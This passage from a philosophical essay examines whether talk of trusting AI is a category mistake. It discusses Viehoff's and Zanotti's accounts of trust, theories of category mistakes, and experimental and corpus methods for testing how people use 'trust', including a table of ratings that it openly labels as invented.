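Viehoff thinks that neither side clearly wins on any of the four. On reliance, he says that distinguishing it from trust helps us manage our vulnerability. We might think "I rely on x, but I wouldn't trust x" about a slightly drunk friend who is our only way home, or about a shaky bridge when a tiger is behind us. This thought is useful on either concept of trust. With the agent-centred concept, we can judge whether our trust could move the friend to drive more carefully, and with the non-agential concept, we can see that we should watch our step on the bridge.

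Nickel argues that allowing more motives lets trust explain more cooperation between people. Viehoff finds no parallel argument for allowing more kinds of trustee, because it is harder to say whether that would also explain more cooperation. The agent-centred view better explains why trusted people cooperate. Its opponents can reply that cooperation is only part of what needs explaining, since people also depend on phones without thinking about it.

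Viehoff challenges the seemingly decisive argument that our emotions support the agent-centred view because only an agent can betray us. He replies that even trust between people often fails without anything as grave as betrayal. When a student he trusted to come to an online office hour does not appear, he is slightly annoyed. He suggests that all failures of trust involve an unexpected reversal, which a violinist also experiences when a bow fails during a concert.

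This is the least convincing of the four draws. Hatherley's burglar would get an unexpected reversal if Jane stayed at home one Monday, but he does not trust her. If betrayal is only surprise, it no longer helps to separate trust from reliance, which was the first of the jobs. Viehoff does describe the violinist's reaction as stronger than surprise, a kind of horror as an extension of her own abilities falls apart. But that is Nguyen's alienation again, and the same doubt applies about whether it is a form of betrayal or only resembles one.

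Viehoff also notes that each side's answers support one another. Someone who ties trust to motives will naturally see betrayal as its characteristic failure, while someone who ties it to not checking will not, so he does not expect a single case to refute either account. But he finds them useful in different areas. The non-agential concept can miss something important about trust between people, since it implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. The agent-centred concept gives little guidance about machines, where it matters a great deal whether we merely use a device or have stopped thinking about it.

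### Why we might want to distrust machines

In real communities people mix the two concepts. Viehoff describes this with the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people think they are applying and the one their practice follows. Staff at Haslanger's children's school, for example, might define "parent" as "biological mother or father" but use the word for whoever mainly looks after the child. Ryan and Al fear a similar mismatch over AI. People might extend the word "trust" to machines but still expect what only a responsible agent could give, which would help companies avoid blame.

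Whether calling AI trustworthy has this effect is an empirical matter. If it does, Viehoff points out, we could either stop applying the word to machines or teach people what it means when we do. He prefers to keep the word, mainly so that we can still distrust machines. Something can be untrustworthy only if it is the kind of thing one can trust, so if the concept covered only agents, we could not properly distrust machines either.

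Suppose a firm makes its staff use a scheduling program that another company designed to keep labour costs down. A worker says that she does not trust it. A strict agent-centred philosopher would have to tell her that she has made a category mistake and can only decline to rely on the program, which her employer forbids. Calling the program unreliable would not express her complaint, since it may cut costs very reliably. Viehoff thinks that when technology is hard to understand and made by large companies with their own aims, people are better off if their language lets them feel distance, anger and resentment towards it. Open distrust might also influence designers in the way therapeutic trust influences a teenager. By treating a product as something that can earn or lose trust, the public signals that it expects the product to do more than function.

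An agent-centred philosopher can reply, as with the insurer's program, that the worker really distrusts the company behind the system. This reply is weaker when the system behaves in ways its builders never intended, because the worker may then have no objection to their motives and still want to check everything it does.

Viehoff's case has a more serious weakness. He is willing to accept resentment towards a machine, even if it is unfitting, because it is useful. But the critics worried that people would feel unfitting warmth towards machines, and companies would find that useful too. To prefer his policy, we would need to know that the resentment does more good than the warmth does harm. Viehoff says this is partly an empirical question and that he is inclined to think the good is greater.

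He also thinks we should widen the concept only so far. If everyone came to use "trust" to mean only unmonitored reliance, saying "I don't trust this product" would no longer carry any moral expectation, and designers could dismiss it. He therefore has some sympathy for a middle position like Nickel's discretion account of medical AI, on which we also expect a system to serve its proper purpose but blame its designers if it fails.

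### Two notions with a common core

In *Keep Trusting*, a 2023 response to Metzinger, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues ask what we gain from the phrase "trustworthy AI". They look for the answer in the European guidelines, where only one of the seven requirements concerns technical robustness and safety. The others include human oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that the phrase is useful because it covers the ethics of designing and using AI as well as its performance. "Reliable AI" would not cover both, and neither would a definition of trust based only on performance.

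One of their examples is a program that detects skin cancer. It may match doctors in tests yet do worse on patients with dark skin if few of its training images showed such skin. Perhaps nobody can reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis or say who is responsible for a wrong one. A critic could answer that a program that fails on dark skin is simply unreliable for those patients. The other two problems support their case better, since a program could be right every time and still leave patients without an explanation.

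Zanotti and colleagues propose that trust in people and trust in AI are distinct notions with a common core. Both start from reliability, add something ethical to it, and provide a kind of guarantee when the trustor is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. If your colleague Jessie holds an old ladder while you climb it, Jessie's obligation not to let you fall on purpose gives you some assurance beyond Jessie's record with ladders. With an AI system, the added assurance comes from fairness, transparency and human oversight. They argue that trust in AI is therefore not conceptual nonsense, because it does not require anyone to attribute goodwill to the system.

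A special notion of trust for AI raises the question of why lifts and thermostats should not each have one too. Its defenders answer that AI systems make decisions with large effects on people's lives, work with much less human guidance than other devices, and often work in ways that nobody can inspect. The systems' conduct is therefore uncertain in something like the way a person's is.

The two cases share less than they seem to, however, because the ethical element belongs to different parties. Jessie has an obligation and can be moved by it, whereas a diagnostic program is fair because its makers worked to make it so and its overseers keep it that way. An agent-centred philosopher could therefore say that "trustworthy AI" is AI from trustworthy people, which is close to Ryan's view. Zanotti and colleagues also consider stretching the word "reliance" to cover ethics and leaving "trust"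 alone. They reply in part that "reliance" can hardly capture the trustor's risk and vulnerability. But a climber hanging from a rope is highly vulnerable too, and everybody agrees that the climber relies on the rope.

In *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025), Zanotti argues that AI ethics should not aim to get people to trust AI. Many things that influence whether people trust a system have little to do with its trustworthiness, some common ways of fostering trust are ethically questionable, and trust might lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are serious and in many cases largely unknown. This aim is common, and Everett and colleagues report that computer scientists are designing AI in ways they hope will make people trust it, so that more people adopt it.

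The title sounds paradoxical because "trustworthy" roughly means "deserving trust", but its advice makes sense if "trusted" means something like "relied on without monitoring". An airline, for example, should keep inspecting its engines even if they deserve every confidence. The European guidelines use "trustworthy" differently, since they make human oversight one of the requirements for trustworthy AI. Somebody keeps watching a system that meets this requirement, so nobody should trust it completely in Nguyen's sense. Zanotti and Ryan both advise against trusting AI, but for different reasons. Ryan thinks AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust, whereas Zanotti's warning that people may stop monitoring AI makes sense only if they can trust it.

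### What is left of the charge of nonsense

If we can choose how to define "trust", Metzinger cannot simply state as a fact that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense. He can still recommend that we use the word only for people, but he would have to defend this by showing that using it more widely does harm. A theory of trust between friends could not show that by itself.

He could also accuse people of shifting between senses of "trust". A company might call its chatbot trustworthy because it has passed accuracy tests and fairness audits, then invite lonely customers to confide in it because it is trustworthy. The tests may justify performance trust, but the company is asking for moral trust. The phrase "trustworthy AI" makes sense in both uses, but it is a mistake to infer the second from the first. Schneier expects companies to exploit this confusion.

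Viehoff doubts that the two sides can settle their dispute by each accepting the other's concept as a second kind of trust, because their accounts classify the same cases in opposite ways. Non-agential accounts imply that Kant's unwatchful neighbours trusted him, and agent-centred accounts deny it. Someone who monitors a friend but still counts on the friend's goodwill trusts the friend on an account like Baier's, but not on Nguyen's. These verdicts conflict, however, only if both are about a single concept. One person can say that a day includes the night and another that it doesn't without contradicting each other, if the first means twenty-four hours and the second means the hours of daylight. Viehoff grants that trust might have such a structure and says that a final assessment would have to consider it, but he sets it aside for reasons of space. This is a large omission, because if "trust"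 already has both senses, we may not need to choose between them.

### Does a chosen definition answer the question?

Suppose a patient asks whether she can trust the program that read her scan. The hospital defines trustworthiness by the European requirements, and a doctor tells her she can trust the program because it meets them. She may have wanted to know whether the diagnosis is likely to be right, whether anyone would notice if it were wrong, or whether anyone involved cares what happens to her. The definition addresses the first two questions but not the third, though the word "trustworthy" may suggest that the doctor has answered all three.

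A familiar objection to conceptual engineering is that a new definition changes the subject. Viehoff replies that a concept which does most of the four jobs does not change the subject. The reply is reasonable, but by his own account two concepts can do all four jobs about equally well when only one of them lets the patient trust the program. Staying on the subject therefore does not guarantee an answer to her question. The doctor would do better to say which sense of "trust" is meant, or to avoid the word and answer her questions one at a time.

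As Nickel observes, nobody has the standing to set the meaning of "trust". Astronomers had an easier task in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Textbooks followed the new usage because the Union had the standing to set it, and everyone could still ask about Pluto's size and orbit. Experts can define "trust" for their own guidelines and questionnaires and explain the definition to their readers, but a patient will go on hearing the word in whatever sense it already has for her.

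## How experimental philosophy of language can test claims about trust

Finding out what "trust" already means to that patient requires studying how people use the word. Philosophers have mostly consulted their own sense of the language instead. Experimental philosophers of language check those judgments against what other speakers say and write.

### From a case to a definition

Most arguments about what trust is use the method of cases, in which a philosopher describes a case, reports what it would be natural to say about it, and generalises. Baier describes Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. She reports that Kant would not have let them down by sleeping in, and concludes that depending on someone's habits falls short of trusting them. Hawley argues in the same way from a colleague who brings too much lunch, and Holton from a choice between a rope and a friend's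 hand. Hardin appealed to usage openly when he wrote that he would not trust an automaton "in our usual sense".

Each of these arguments includes a claim about what competent speakers would say. Researchers can test that claim by surveying speakers, but they cannot test the whole argument this way. For example, people might all agree that the neighbours merely relied on Kant without agreeing that goodwill was what was missing. A survey can also show whether people think feeling betrayed is a fitting response to a machine's failure, but not whether it is.

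Tallant and Andow, in *English language and philosophy*, explain why philosophers should care about usage. Someone who asks what freedom is wants to know about the thing people call freedom, so a theory unrelated to how anyone uses the word is a theory of something else. But Tallant and Andow also deny that we can infer a concept directly from a community's usage. People who call whales fish can discover that they were wrong, which would be impossible if everything they called a fish were a fish. Usage is therefore evidence about what trust is, though it may not be decisive.

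### What "nonsense" could mean

Philosophers who call trust in AI nonsense usually mean that it involves a category mistake. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses this charge under the heading "Is trust in AI a category error?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives standard examples such as "The number two is blue" and "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast". These sound wrong in a different way from the false "2 + 2 = 5" and the ungrammatical "The ran this". Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of category mistakes, so philosophers identify them by their resemblance to the standard examples.

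Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", hoped to dissolve philosophical problems by showing that the sentences that raised them were category mistakes and therefore meaningless. In 1954 Arthur Prior complained that anyone who thought such sentences false rather than meaningless was now treated as a heretic. W. V. Quine also thought them false, and in 1960 he called the orthodox view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Philosophers and linguists still disagree about what is wrong with category mistakes, so calling "Anna trusts the AI" a category mistake could mean several things.

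| What is wrong with "The number two is green" | What would be wrong with "Anna trusts the AI" |
|---|---|
| It is ungrammatical | It breaks a rule of grammar, as "Anna trust the AI" does |
| It is grammatical but has no meaning | It has no meaning, so nobody can believe it or deny it |
| It has a meaning but makes no claim | Its words are in order, but it does not tell us anything about Anna |
| It makes a claim that is neither true nor false | It tells us something about Anna that is neither true nor false |
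| It is false, and too obviously false to be worth saying | It is false whatever Anna thinks, and everyone should see that |
| It takes something false for granted | It takes for granted that the AI has, for example, goodwill or commitments |

Several arguments suggest that category mistakes are grammatical and meaningful. "John said that the number two is green" is a good sentence, whereas "John said that rides boy the on" is not. It is hard to see how the first could be meaningful if "the number two is green" meant nothing. "The thing I am thinking about is green" sounds fine if the speaker is thinking about a pen and odd if the speaker is thinking about the number two, but a sentence does not lose its grammar or meaning when the speaker's thoughts change. Likewise, "Anna trusts whatever produced this translation" is meaningful if a colleague produced the translation, so it is also meaningful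 if a program did.

Perhaps the sentence has a meaning but is neither true nor false. This conflicts with two principles most people would accept, that a claim is true exactly when things are as it describes, and false exactly when they are not. Suppose the claim that two is green is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, two is not green. Since it is not false, it is not the case that two is not green. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone who holds this view has to give up one of the principles.

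Others say that category mistakes are false, and that they sound odd because listeners expect speakers to say what they believe and nobody could believe a category mistake. But "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false and does not sound odd in the same way. "Anna trusts the AI" fits this account even less well, since many people do not find it obviously false.

The account that best suits the dispute over trust is that category mistakes break a presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted. "George stopped smoking" takes for granted that George used to smoke. So does "George didn't stop smoking", because presuppositions survive negation. But a sentence no longer takes something for granted when an "if" clause supplies it, as in "If George used to smoke, he has stopped". Category mistakes behave the same way. "The number two isn't green" is as odd as "The number two is green",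 but "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" is merely surprising.

An agent-centred philosopher could say that "trust" presupposes a trustee with motives or commitments. If so, "Anna doesn't trust the ladder" should sound as odd as "Anna trusts the ladder", and "If ladders have motives, Anna trusts this one" should sound better than either. Metzinger's remark that machines are not trustworthy would also have the same fault as the phrase he was attacking. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that people may be right to distrust a system if there is good reason to think others are using it against their interests. If trusting an AI system is a category mistake, then distrusting one, as they recommend, is a mistake of the same kind.

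On one version of this account, whether a sentence sounds like a category mistake depends on what the people in the conversation take for granted, even if it is false. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who know of churches that ordain women. "Anna trusts the AI" could sound fine to people who think that AI systems have intentions and odd to people who do not, though both groups mean the same thing by "trust". An agent-centred philosopher can therefore accept that many speakers find the sentence natural and say that they understand the word "trust" but are wrong about AI.

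The presupposition need not be that the trustee is a person. Ofra Magidor, who defends a presuppositional account, points out that a mathematician can explain that polynomials, like numbers, can be prime or composite, and then call a particular polynomial prime. If "prime" presupposed that its subject was a number, that remark would sound odd. The word seems to presuppose only that its subject is prime or composite. Similarly, someone could say, "Not only people but also some programs keep commitments. This program, for example, I trust." If that sounds acceptable, "trust" presupposes at most that the trustee can keep commitments, and the slogan "people trust people, not technology" does not describe a rule of English.

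### Ratings and short scenarios

Researchers can test whether a sentence makes sense to people by asking them to rate it, usually on a numbered scale. The method is inexpensive and lets researchers compare sentences that differ by a single word. But the question has to be clear, because someone who thinks that AI makes too many mistakes may understand "I trust the AI" perfectly and still give it a low rating because they disagree with it. Sentences about a third person, such as "Anna trusts the AI system to translate the letter", reduce this risk. Adding "2 + 2 = 5" and "The number two is blue" to the list shows whether participants distinguish false sentences from ones that make no sense.

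Readers also reinterpret odd sentences to make sense of them. If a waiter says that the ham sandwich left without paying, we understand that he means the customer who ordered it. Participants may likewise take "Anna trusts the AI" to mean that she trusts the company behind it, and rate the sentence highly for that reason. Researchers can check for this by asking participants to say in their own words what Anna expects, and of whom.

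A rating also records only a reader's final judgment. Fischer and Herbelot (2022), in *How understanding shapes reasoning*, point out that words trigger automatic inferences. When we read "tomato", for example, we assume something red unless told otherwise. People are not aware of making these inferences and so cannot report them, which is why the paper recommends that philosophers add methods from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. In one such method, researchers have people read a sentence that goes on to contradict a suspected inference. Readers who have made the inference need extra effort to resolve the conflict, so their pupils widen, they read for longer, and they may find the sentence less plausible.

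Researchers could use this method to test Baier's theory of trust without asking participants for a theory of their own. They could compare "Anna trusts her brother, who doesn't care what happens to her" with "Anna relies on her brother, who doesn't care what happens to her". If "trust" leads readers to expect goodwill, the first sentence should be harder to understand. They could then replace the brother with a satnav. It is strange to mention that a satnav doesn't care with either verb, so they would need to test whether "trusts" makes the sentence harder to understand than "relies on" does. If it does not, people apply "trust" to machines without expecting goodwill.

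Short scenarios, or vignettes, come closest to the method of cases. Joshua Knobe (2003) used them to test whether our concept of intentional action is sensitive to good and bad outcomes. As Chartrand (2022) reconstructs the experiment in *Modeling and Corpus Methods in Experimental Philosophy*, if the concept is sensitive in this way, people who read a short story should be more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. Each step from theory to story needs an assumption. For example, readers might call a harmful side effect intentional because they want somebody to blame, and then their answers would show little about the concept.

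Baier's poisoned shop could become an experiment of this kind. In one version, Maya buys food from the open shelves because guards would catch anyone who tampered with it. In the other, she buys it because she thinks the other customers would never want to hurt anyone. Participants rate how far they agree that Maya trusts the other customers. Baier's account predicts more agreement in the version without guards. But guards also suggest danger, so participants might agree less in the version with guards only because they think Maya feels less safe there. The stories would have to make clear that she is equally sure the food is safe in both.

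### Searching large collections of text

Participants in an experiment know that they are being studied, and they respond to sentences the researcher has chosen. To see what people say unprompted, researchers can search a corpus, a large collection of text such as the British National Corpus. They could count how often "trust" is followed by a person, an institution, a machine or a natural object. These counts can show that a use exists and is common. In one study that Chartrand reviews, a philosopher found that what people ordinarily mean by being "disposed to" do something is quite different from what philosophers mean by a disposition.

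A corpus is much worse at showing that a sentence makes no sense. "I trust the moon" may be absent because it is nonsense or because hardly anyone has had a reason to write it. A search for "trust" also returns charitable trusts, hospital trusts and letters that begin "I trust you are well", so researchers have to sort the results by hand or train a program to do it.

Word counts also need something to compare them with. James Andow searched a large archive of academic journals for "intuition" and related words to find out why philosophers had begun to use "intuition" so much more often. He found a similar rise across much of academia, and data from *Time* magazine and fiction suggested that the word had become more common in general. The rise therefore did not show that philosophers had changed their methods. Similarly, if "trust in AI" has become more frequent, researchers would need to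 check whether "reliance on AI" has too, and how much more often people now write about AI at all.

Chartrand calls corpus studies quasi-experiments, because the texts already exist and the researcher cannot assign writers at random to different conditions. Comparisons partly make up for this, but only 13 of the 43 studies in Chartrand's review used one to rule out other explanations, and slightly fewer than half used statistical tests. Tallant and Andow add that the people whose writing goes into the widely available corpora may not represent speakers in general.

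### She trusts her brother and her brakes

A traditional way to test whether a word has one sense or several is to join two of its uses in one sentence. "He ran a marathon and a small hotel" sounds like a joke because "ran" has to mean one thing for the marathon and another for the hotel. If "She trusts her brother and her brakes" sounds like a joke too, that is evidence that "trust" has different senses for people and for things. Counting how often people use each sentence, or having them rate how natural it sounds, doesn't settle the question. "She trusts her brother" and "She trusts her brakes" may both be common and natural even if "trust" has two senses, as "He ran a marathon" and "He ran a small hotel" are.

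However, pairing a brother with brakes sounds funny whatever the verb. Researchers would have to compare "She trusts her brother and her brakes" with "She relies on her brother and her brakes" and "She forgot her brother and her brakes". Different senses of "trust" can explain the effect only if the first sentence sounds more like a joke than the other two.

A sentence that combines two uses of "trust" can sound fine even if the word has more than one sense. Many words have several related senses, which linguists call polysemy, and some of these senses combine easily. In "Lunch was delicious but took for ever", "delicious" describes the food and "took for ever" describes the meal as an event, but nobody notices the change. So if a combined sentence clearly sounds like a joke, that is better evidence for separate senses than a natural-sounding sentence is for a single sense.

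When a word has two senses, people can sometimes affirm it in one and deny it in the other without contradicting themselves, as in the earlier example of a day that does or does not include the night. For trust, the test sentence might be "He trusts the program to be right, but he doesn't really trust it". If people find that sensible, they may be separating performance trust from moral trust, although they might also take "really" to mean "completely". Comparisons provide another test. A remark and a knife can both be sharp, but it is odd to ask which is sharper. "I trust my sister more than my satnav" does not sound odd in that way, which suggests that we put both kinds of trust on the same scale.

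### Two verbs and five objects

An experiment can cross two verbs, "trusts" and "relies on", with five objects. In the test sentences, Anna trusts, or relies on, a friend to lock the shop, an AI system to translate a letter, a ladder to hold her weight, the moon to light her path, and the number five to help her. Participants rate how much sense each sentence makes, from 1 (none) to 7 (perfect sense). Each participant sees any given object with only one verb, because people who saw both would soon guess the study's purpose.

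"Relies on" serves as the baseline. On all four positions, Anna can rely on the friend, the AI system, the ladder and the moon, but not on the number five, which does not do anything. If a sentence sounds odd with both verbs, its oddness has nothing to do with trust. The positions differ in what they predict about "trusts".

| Anna trusts … | AI can be relied on but not trusted | Trust needs no agent | Some AI systems are agents enough | "Trust" has several senses |
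|---|---|---|---|---|
| a friend | Makes sense | Makes sense | Makes sense | Makes sense in every sense |
| an AI system | Odd | Makes sense | Makes sense | Makes sense as performance trust |
| a ladder | Odd | Makes sense | Odd | Makes sense as performance trust |
| the moon | Odd | Makes sense | Odd | Depends on whether performance trust covers things nobody made |
| the number five | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd |

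The column for trust without an agent follows Nguyen's view that Anna trusts the moon if she does not question whether it will light her path. The table leaves out the view that "trust" in everyday language often just means "reliance". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* attributes this observation to Mark Coeckelbergh. If the two words were fully interchangeable, participants should give them the same ratings for all five objects.

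Judgments about the AI system and the ladder best distinguish the positions. Anyone who thinks that trust needs an agent should expect talk of trusting the ladder to sound wrong, whatever they think of AI. Chen and Pritchard both accept trust in AI in some form, but for reasons that lead to different predictions. If AI systems can be trusted because they have enough intentionality, trusting the ladder should still sound wrong, but it should sound acceptable if there is such a thing as object trust.

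The following ratings are invented, to show how a researcher would read a result.

| Invented average ratings, 1 to 7 | "trusts" | "relies on" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a friend | 6.5 | 6.3 | −0.2 |
| an AI system | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| a ladder | 4.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| the moon | 2.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| the number five | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The number five has the lowest rating in the "trusts" column, but the moon is more informative. Participants find it much more acceptable to say that Anna relies on the moon than that she trusts it, so they are objecting to something about trust. For the number five, they rate both verbs equally low. Researchers can see this difference only by testing both verbs.

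These figures would count against the view that people can only rely on AI, if that view is about the ordinary word "trust", since 5.6 is close to the rating for a friend. They would also raise problems for the other views. Nguyen's account does not explain why "trusts" is rated so much lower than "relies on" for the moon. If trust requires an agent and AI systems count as agents, the ladder should be rated about as low as the moon, but it is above the middle of the scale. The view that "trust" has several senses fits best, though partly because it makes the vaguest predictions, so its defenders would need independent evidence of separate senses, such as people finding the sentence about the brother and the brakes strained.

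An average can also hide disagreement. The ladder sentence could average 4.8 because most people find it fairly sensible, or because half gave it a 7 and the rest averaged 2.6. In the second case, the average would represent neither group, and the participants would be using different concepts, or the same concept with different beliefs about ladders.

Defenders of the agent-centred view can reply that participants rate the AI sentence highly because they think AI systems have the motives that "trust" presupposes. So the experiment should end by asking participants whether the AI system can mean well or keep its word. The agent-centred account predicts high ratings from people who answer yes and low ratings from people who answer no. If people who answer no also give high ratings, a mistaken belief that AI systems have motives cannot explain those ratings. Everett and colleagues mention a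 study of sentences about AI, the moon and the number five, in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

### Are philosophers better judges?

A philosopher might dismiss all such ratings because most participants have never studied philosophy. We do not ask passers-by whether a proof is valid, and philosophers spend years learning to apply concepts to difficult cases. Defenders of experiments can reply that years of reading about trust as reliance plus goodwill have distorted philosophers' sense of how the word is ordinarily used.

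Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, tested both ideas, though with "see" and "aware of" instead of "trust". Eight earlier studies, all on ethics, had directly compared philosophers' judgements with other people's, and all found that irrelevant factors or biases influenced the philosophers too. For example, the order in which ethicists read a set of cases affected their verdicts as much as other people's.

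Fischer and colleagues looked for what they call linguistic salience bias. When one sense of a word is much more familiar than the others, readers cannot completely set aside what they associate with it, even where the word plainly means something else. For example, "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him" and "Jack is aware of the problems that lie behind him" both mean that Jack knows what problems he had in the past. But if readers still half picture Jack looking at something, the sentence with "sees" will seem less plausible, because we usually see things in front of us, not behind us.

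The researchers first checked which meanings of the verbs people encounter most often. They took at least 1,000 sentences from each of three collections and counted how many uses of each verb referred to sensory perception.

| Share of uses about perception | "see" | "aware of" |
|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 71% | 21% |
| Two encyclopedias of philosophy | 59% | 40% |
| Ten books on the philosophy of perception | 60% | 91% |

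Perception is the dominant sense of "see" in both general English and books on perception, but it is the dominant sense of "aware of" only in those books. If specialist reading distorts people's judgements, philosophers of perception should therefore have trouble with "aware of" that other people do not have.

The participants were 92 psychology undergraduates, 72 philosophers with doctorates who did not work on perception, and 22 who did. They rated the plausibility of 48 test sentences, mixed with others, from 1 to 5. All three groups found sentences like the one about Jack less plausible with "sees" than with "is aware of". The size of the difference (Cohen's *d*) was 0.40 for the students, 0.69 for the other philosophers and 0.78 for the philosophers of perception.

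Fischer and colleagues do not think philosophers are more biased than students, despite the wider gap between philosophers' ratings of the "sees" and "aware of" sentences. All three groups rated the "sees" sentences about the same, near the middle of the scale. The gap was wider among philosophers mainly because they rated the "aware of" sentences higher. In an earlier study, psychology students gave a rating of about 4 to a plain version, which stated that Jack knew what problems he had in the past. So all three groups underrated the "sees" sentences by similar amounts.

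Philosophers did show some extra skill. They found "Chuck is aware of the spot on the wall behind him" more plausible than the students did, presumably because they more easily set aside the idea that he must be looking at it. The difference was smaller, and not statistically significant, for sentences about abstract things like problems. This skill did not prevent their bias over "see".

Specialist reading had no measurable effect either. Philosophers of perception rated the "aware of" sentences slightly lower than other philosophers, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. With only 22 people in the group, this is weak evidence that reading has no effect. Fischer and colleagues suggest that even specialists meet the phrase more often elsewhere, in its everyday sense, because the ten books use it only 375 times per million words. They conclude that specialists would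 have to use a word very frequently in an unusual sense before this changed how they heard it, and suggest "know" as a possible case.

"Trust" may be another, since philosophers who write about trust probably read the word many thousands of times in discussions that contrast it with reliance. So although the study gives a reason to doubt that philosophical training makes someone a better judge of "I trust the AI", it leaves open whether years of work on trust make that judgment worse. Researchers could find out by giving the sentences about Anna to philosophers of trust, other philosophers and non-philosophers.

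The bias also makes any low rating harder to interpret, whoever gives it. Readers found "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him" less plausible than a sentence with the same meaning, even though it makes sense. If people associate "trust" mainly with friends and family, "Anna trusts the ladder" may similarly sound strange to someone who fully understands it. A middling rating is therefore poor evidence of a category mistake, and researchers would do better to look for sentences that sound as bad as the ones about the number five.

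The name given to the trustee matters too. Fischer and colleagues report an experiment about imaginary beings with bodies and behaviour like ours, but in whom "all is dark inside". Twice as many people accepted that these beings had no conscious experience when the description called them "zombies" as when it called them "duplicates". "Assistant", "agent" and "program" may not be neutral names for an AI system. An assistant is usually somebody who works for you, so participants who read that Anna trusts her AI assistant may assume that it has goodwill towards her. Researchers should try their test sentences and thought experiments with more than one of these names.

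## What experiments find about how people speak of trusting AI

In *Trust in AI Is Not a Conceptual Confusion* (2026), forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, Ethan Landes, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett asked people about real counterparts of the sentences on AI, the moon and the number five. The paper's abstract on PhilPeople describes a rift between researchers who study what leads people to trust AI and philosophers, who widely think this research rests on a confusion.

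### AI, the moon and the number five

According to Everett and colleagues, participants found "I trust the AI" sensible and natural, but not "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". Participants also thought that AI, like other social agents, is the kind of thing that can have good intentions.

Participants rejected two of the three sentences, so a general willingness to accept odd sentences cannot explain why they accepted the one about AI. They also treated AI differently from the moon, which counts against the claim that talk of trusting AI is "conceptual nonsense" in ordinary English. The result is also awkward for Nguyen, because under his definition people can trust the moon.

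However, someone who trusts an AI system only as they trust their brakes would accept the first sentence and reject the other two, and so would someone who thinks of AI as an agent. A sentence about a ladder could tell these two people apart, unlike the one about the moon. The finding about good intentions suggests that participants thought of AI as an agent, but a person can believe that AI systems mean well and still be talking about accuracy when they say "I trust the AI".

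The sentences also leave out what the trustee is supposed to do. Readers can easily think of a task for an AI system, such as translating a letter, but few have one in mind for the moon. "I trust the moon to be up by ten" sounds better than "I trust the moon", at least to someone planning a night walk, so some of the oddness of the shorter sentence may come from the missing task.

Participants may also have taken "trust" to mean "rely on". Zanotti and colleagues consider the two nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, as in "I trust my scale". The sentence about the moon is evidence against this explanation only if "I rely on the moon" sounds better to participants than "I trust the moon".

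Everett and colleagues also cite the experiment as a sign that people credit AI with capacities for agency that it lacks. Even if people do make this mistake, the paper's title could still be correct, because being wrong about what machines are like is different from being confused about the concept of trust.

*The Ethics of Terminology* is more sceptical about evidence of this kind. It argues that people exaggerate the evidence when they defend human terms for AI on the grounds that the terms match what non-experts think. Folk beliefs about AI may be inconsistent, or close to "semi-propositional", meaning roughly that people accept them without having settled exactly what they mean. A pupil who sincerely says that space is curved may have a belief like this, and so may a participant who agrees that AI can have good intentions but later treats the same system like a calculator.

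Claessens and Everett worked on both the experiment and the review that summarises it, and Everett also co-wrote two of the other studies discussed here. A replication by independent researchers would add a good deal to the evidence.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Most research on trust in AI assumes that the phrase makes sense. Researchers ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the system", and people who answer have already accepted the wording. These studies are therefore a poor test of whether trusting AI is a category mistake. They are more useful for finding out what people mean by "trust", provided the statements distinguish between kinds of trust.

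Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman (2021) designed a 16-item questionnaire about trust in robots, with two groups of items for performance trust and two for moral trust. Everett and colleagues give the following examples and figures. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to the items in a group go together, with 1 as the maximum.

| Kind of trust | Group | Example item | Cronbach's alpha |
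|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliability | "Can count on" | 0.92 |
| Performance | Capability | "Skilled" | 0.92 |
| Moral | Sincerity | "Authentic" | 0.79 |
| Moral | Ethicality | "Has integrity" | 0.81 |

The answers about morality correlate with one another, though less strongly than the answers about performance. If calling a robot authentic were meaningless, we might expect people to answer such items more or less at random. But a general liking for robots could produce the same pattern, since people who like a robot tend to agree with anything nice said about it.

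Malle and Ullman also let respondents mark an item as not fitting the robot, instead of giving it a low score. A respondent who gives a robot the lowest score for sincerity judges it insincere, whereas one who says that "sincere" does not fit makes the judgement that Ryan and Hatherley make about AI in the philosophical debate. Without this option, both may choose the lowest number, and the researcher cannot tell them apart.

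Averages can mislead when people are allowed to answer that an item does not fit. Suppose 100 people rate a warehouse robot, 70 of them say that "has integrity" does not fit, and the other 30 give the robot a fairly high score for integrity. A researcher who averages only the 30 scores will report fairly high moral trust in the robot, even though most people said that integrity does not apply to it. The share of people who say that an item does not fit is therefore as informative as the average, and more informative about whether trust in AI makes sense.

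Other questionnaires are based on different ideas of trust. Everett and colleagues compare twelve questionnaires, and only six have items about both performance and morality. The statements below all come from scales that researchers have used to measure trust in machines.

| Statement | What someone who agrees with it expects |
|---|---|
| "The system performs the task accurately." | That the system will do its job well |
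| "I believe that (—) will act in my best interest" | That the system will put the user's interests first |
| "The developers are trustworthy" | That the people who built the system are honest and competent |
| "I trust the system" | Any of these, or all of them |

Metzinger could agree with the statement about developers, since he thinks people can be trustworthy. The dash in the second statement stands for the name of a system. People who agree with that statement expect from the system something close to what Hardin thought we could never expect of an automaton. A high score for "trust in AI" can thus mean that people are confident in a tool, that they think it is on their side, or that they think well of a company.

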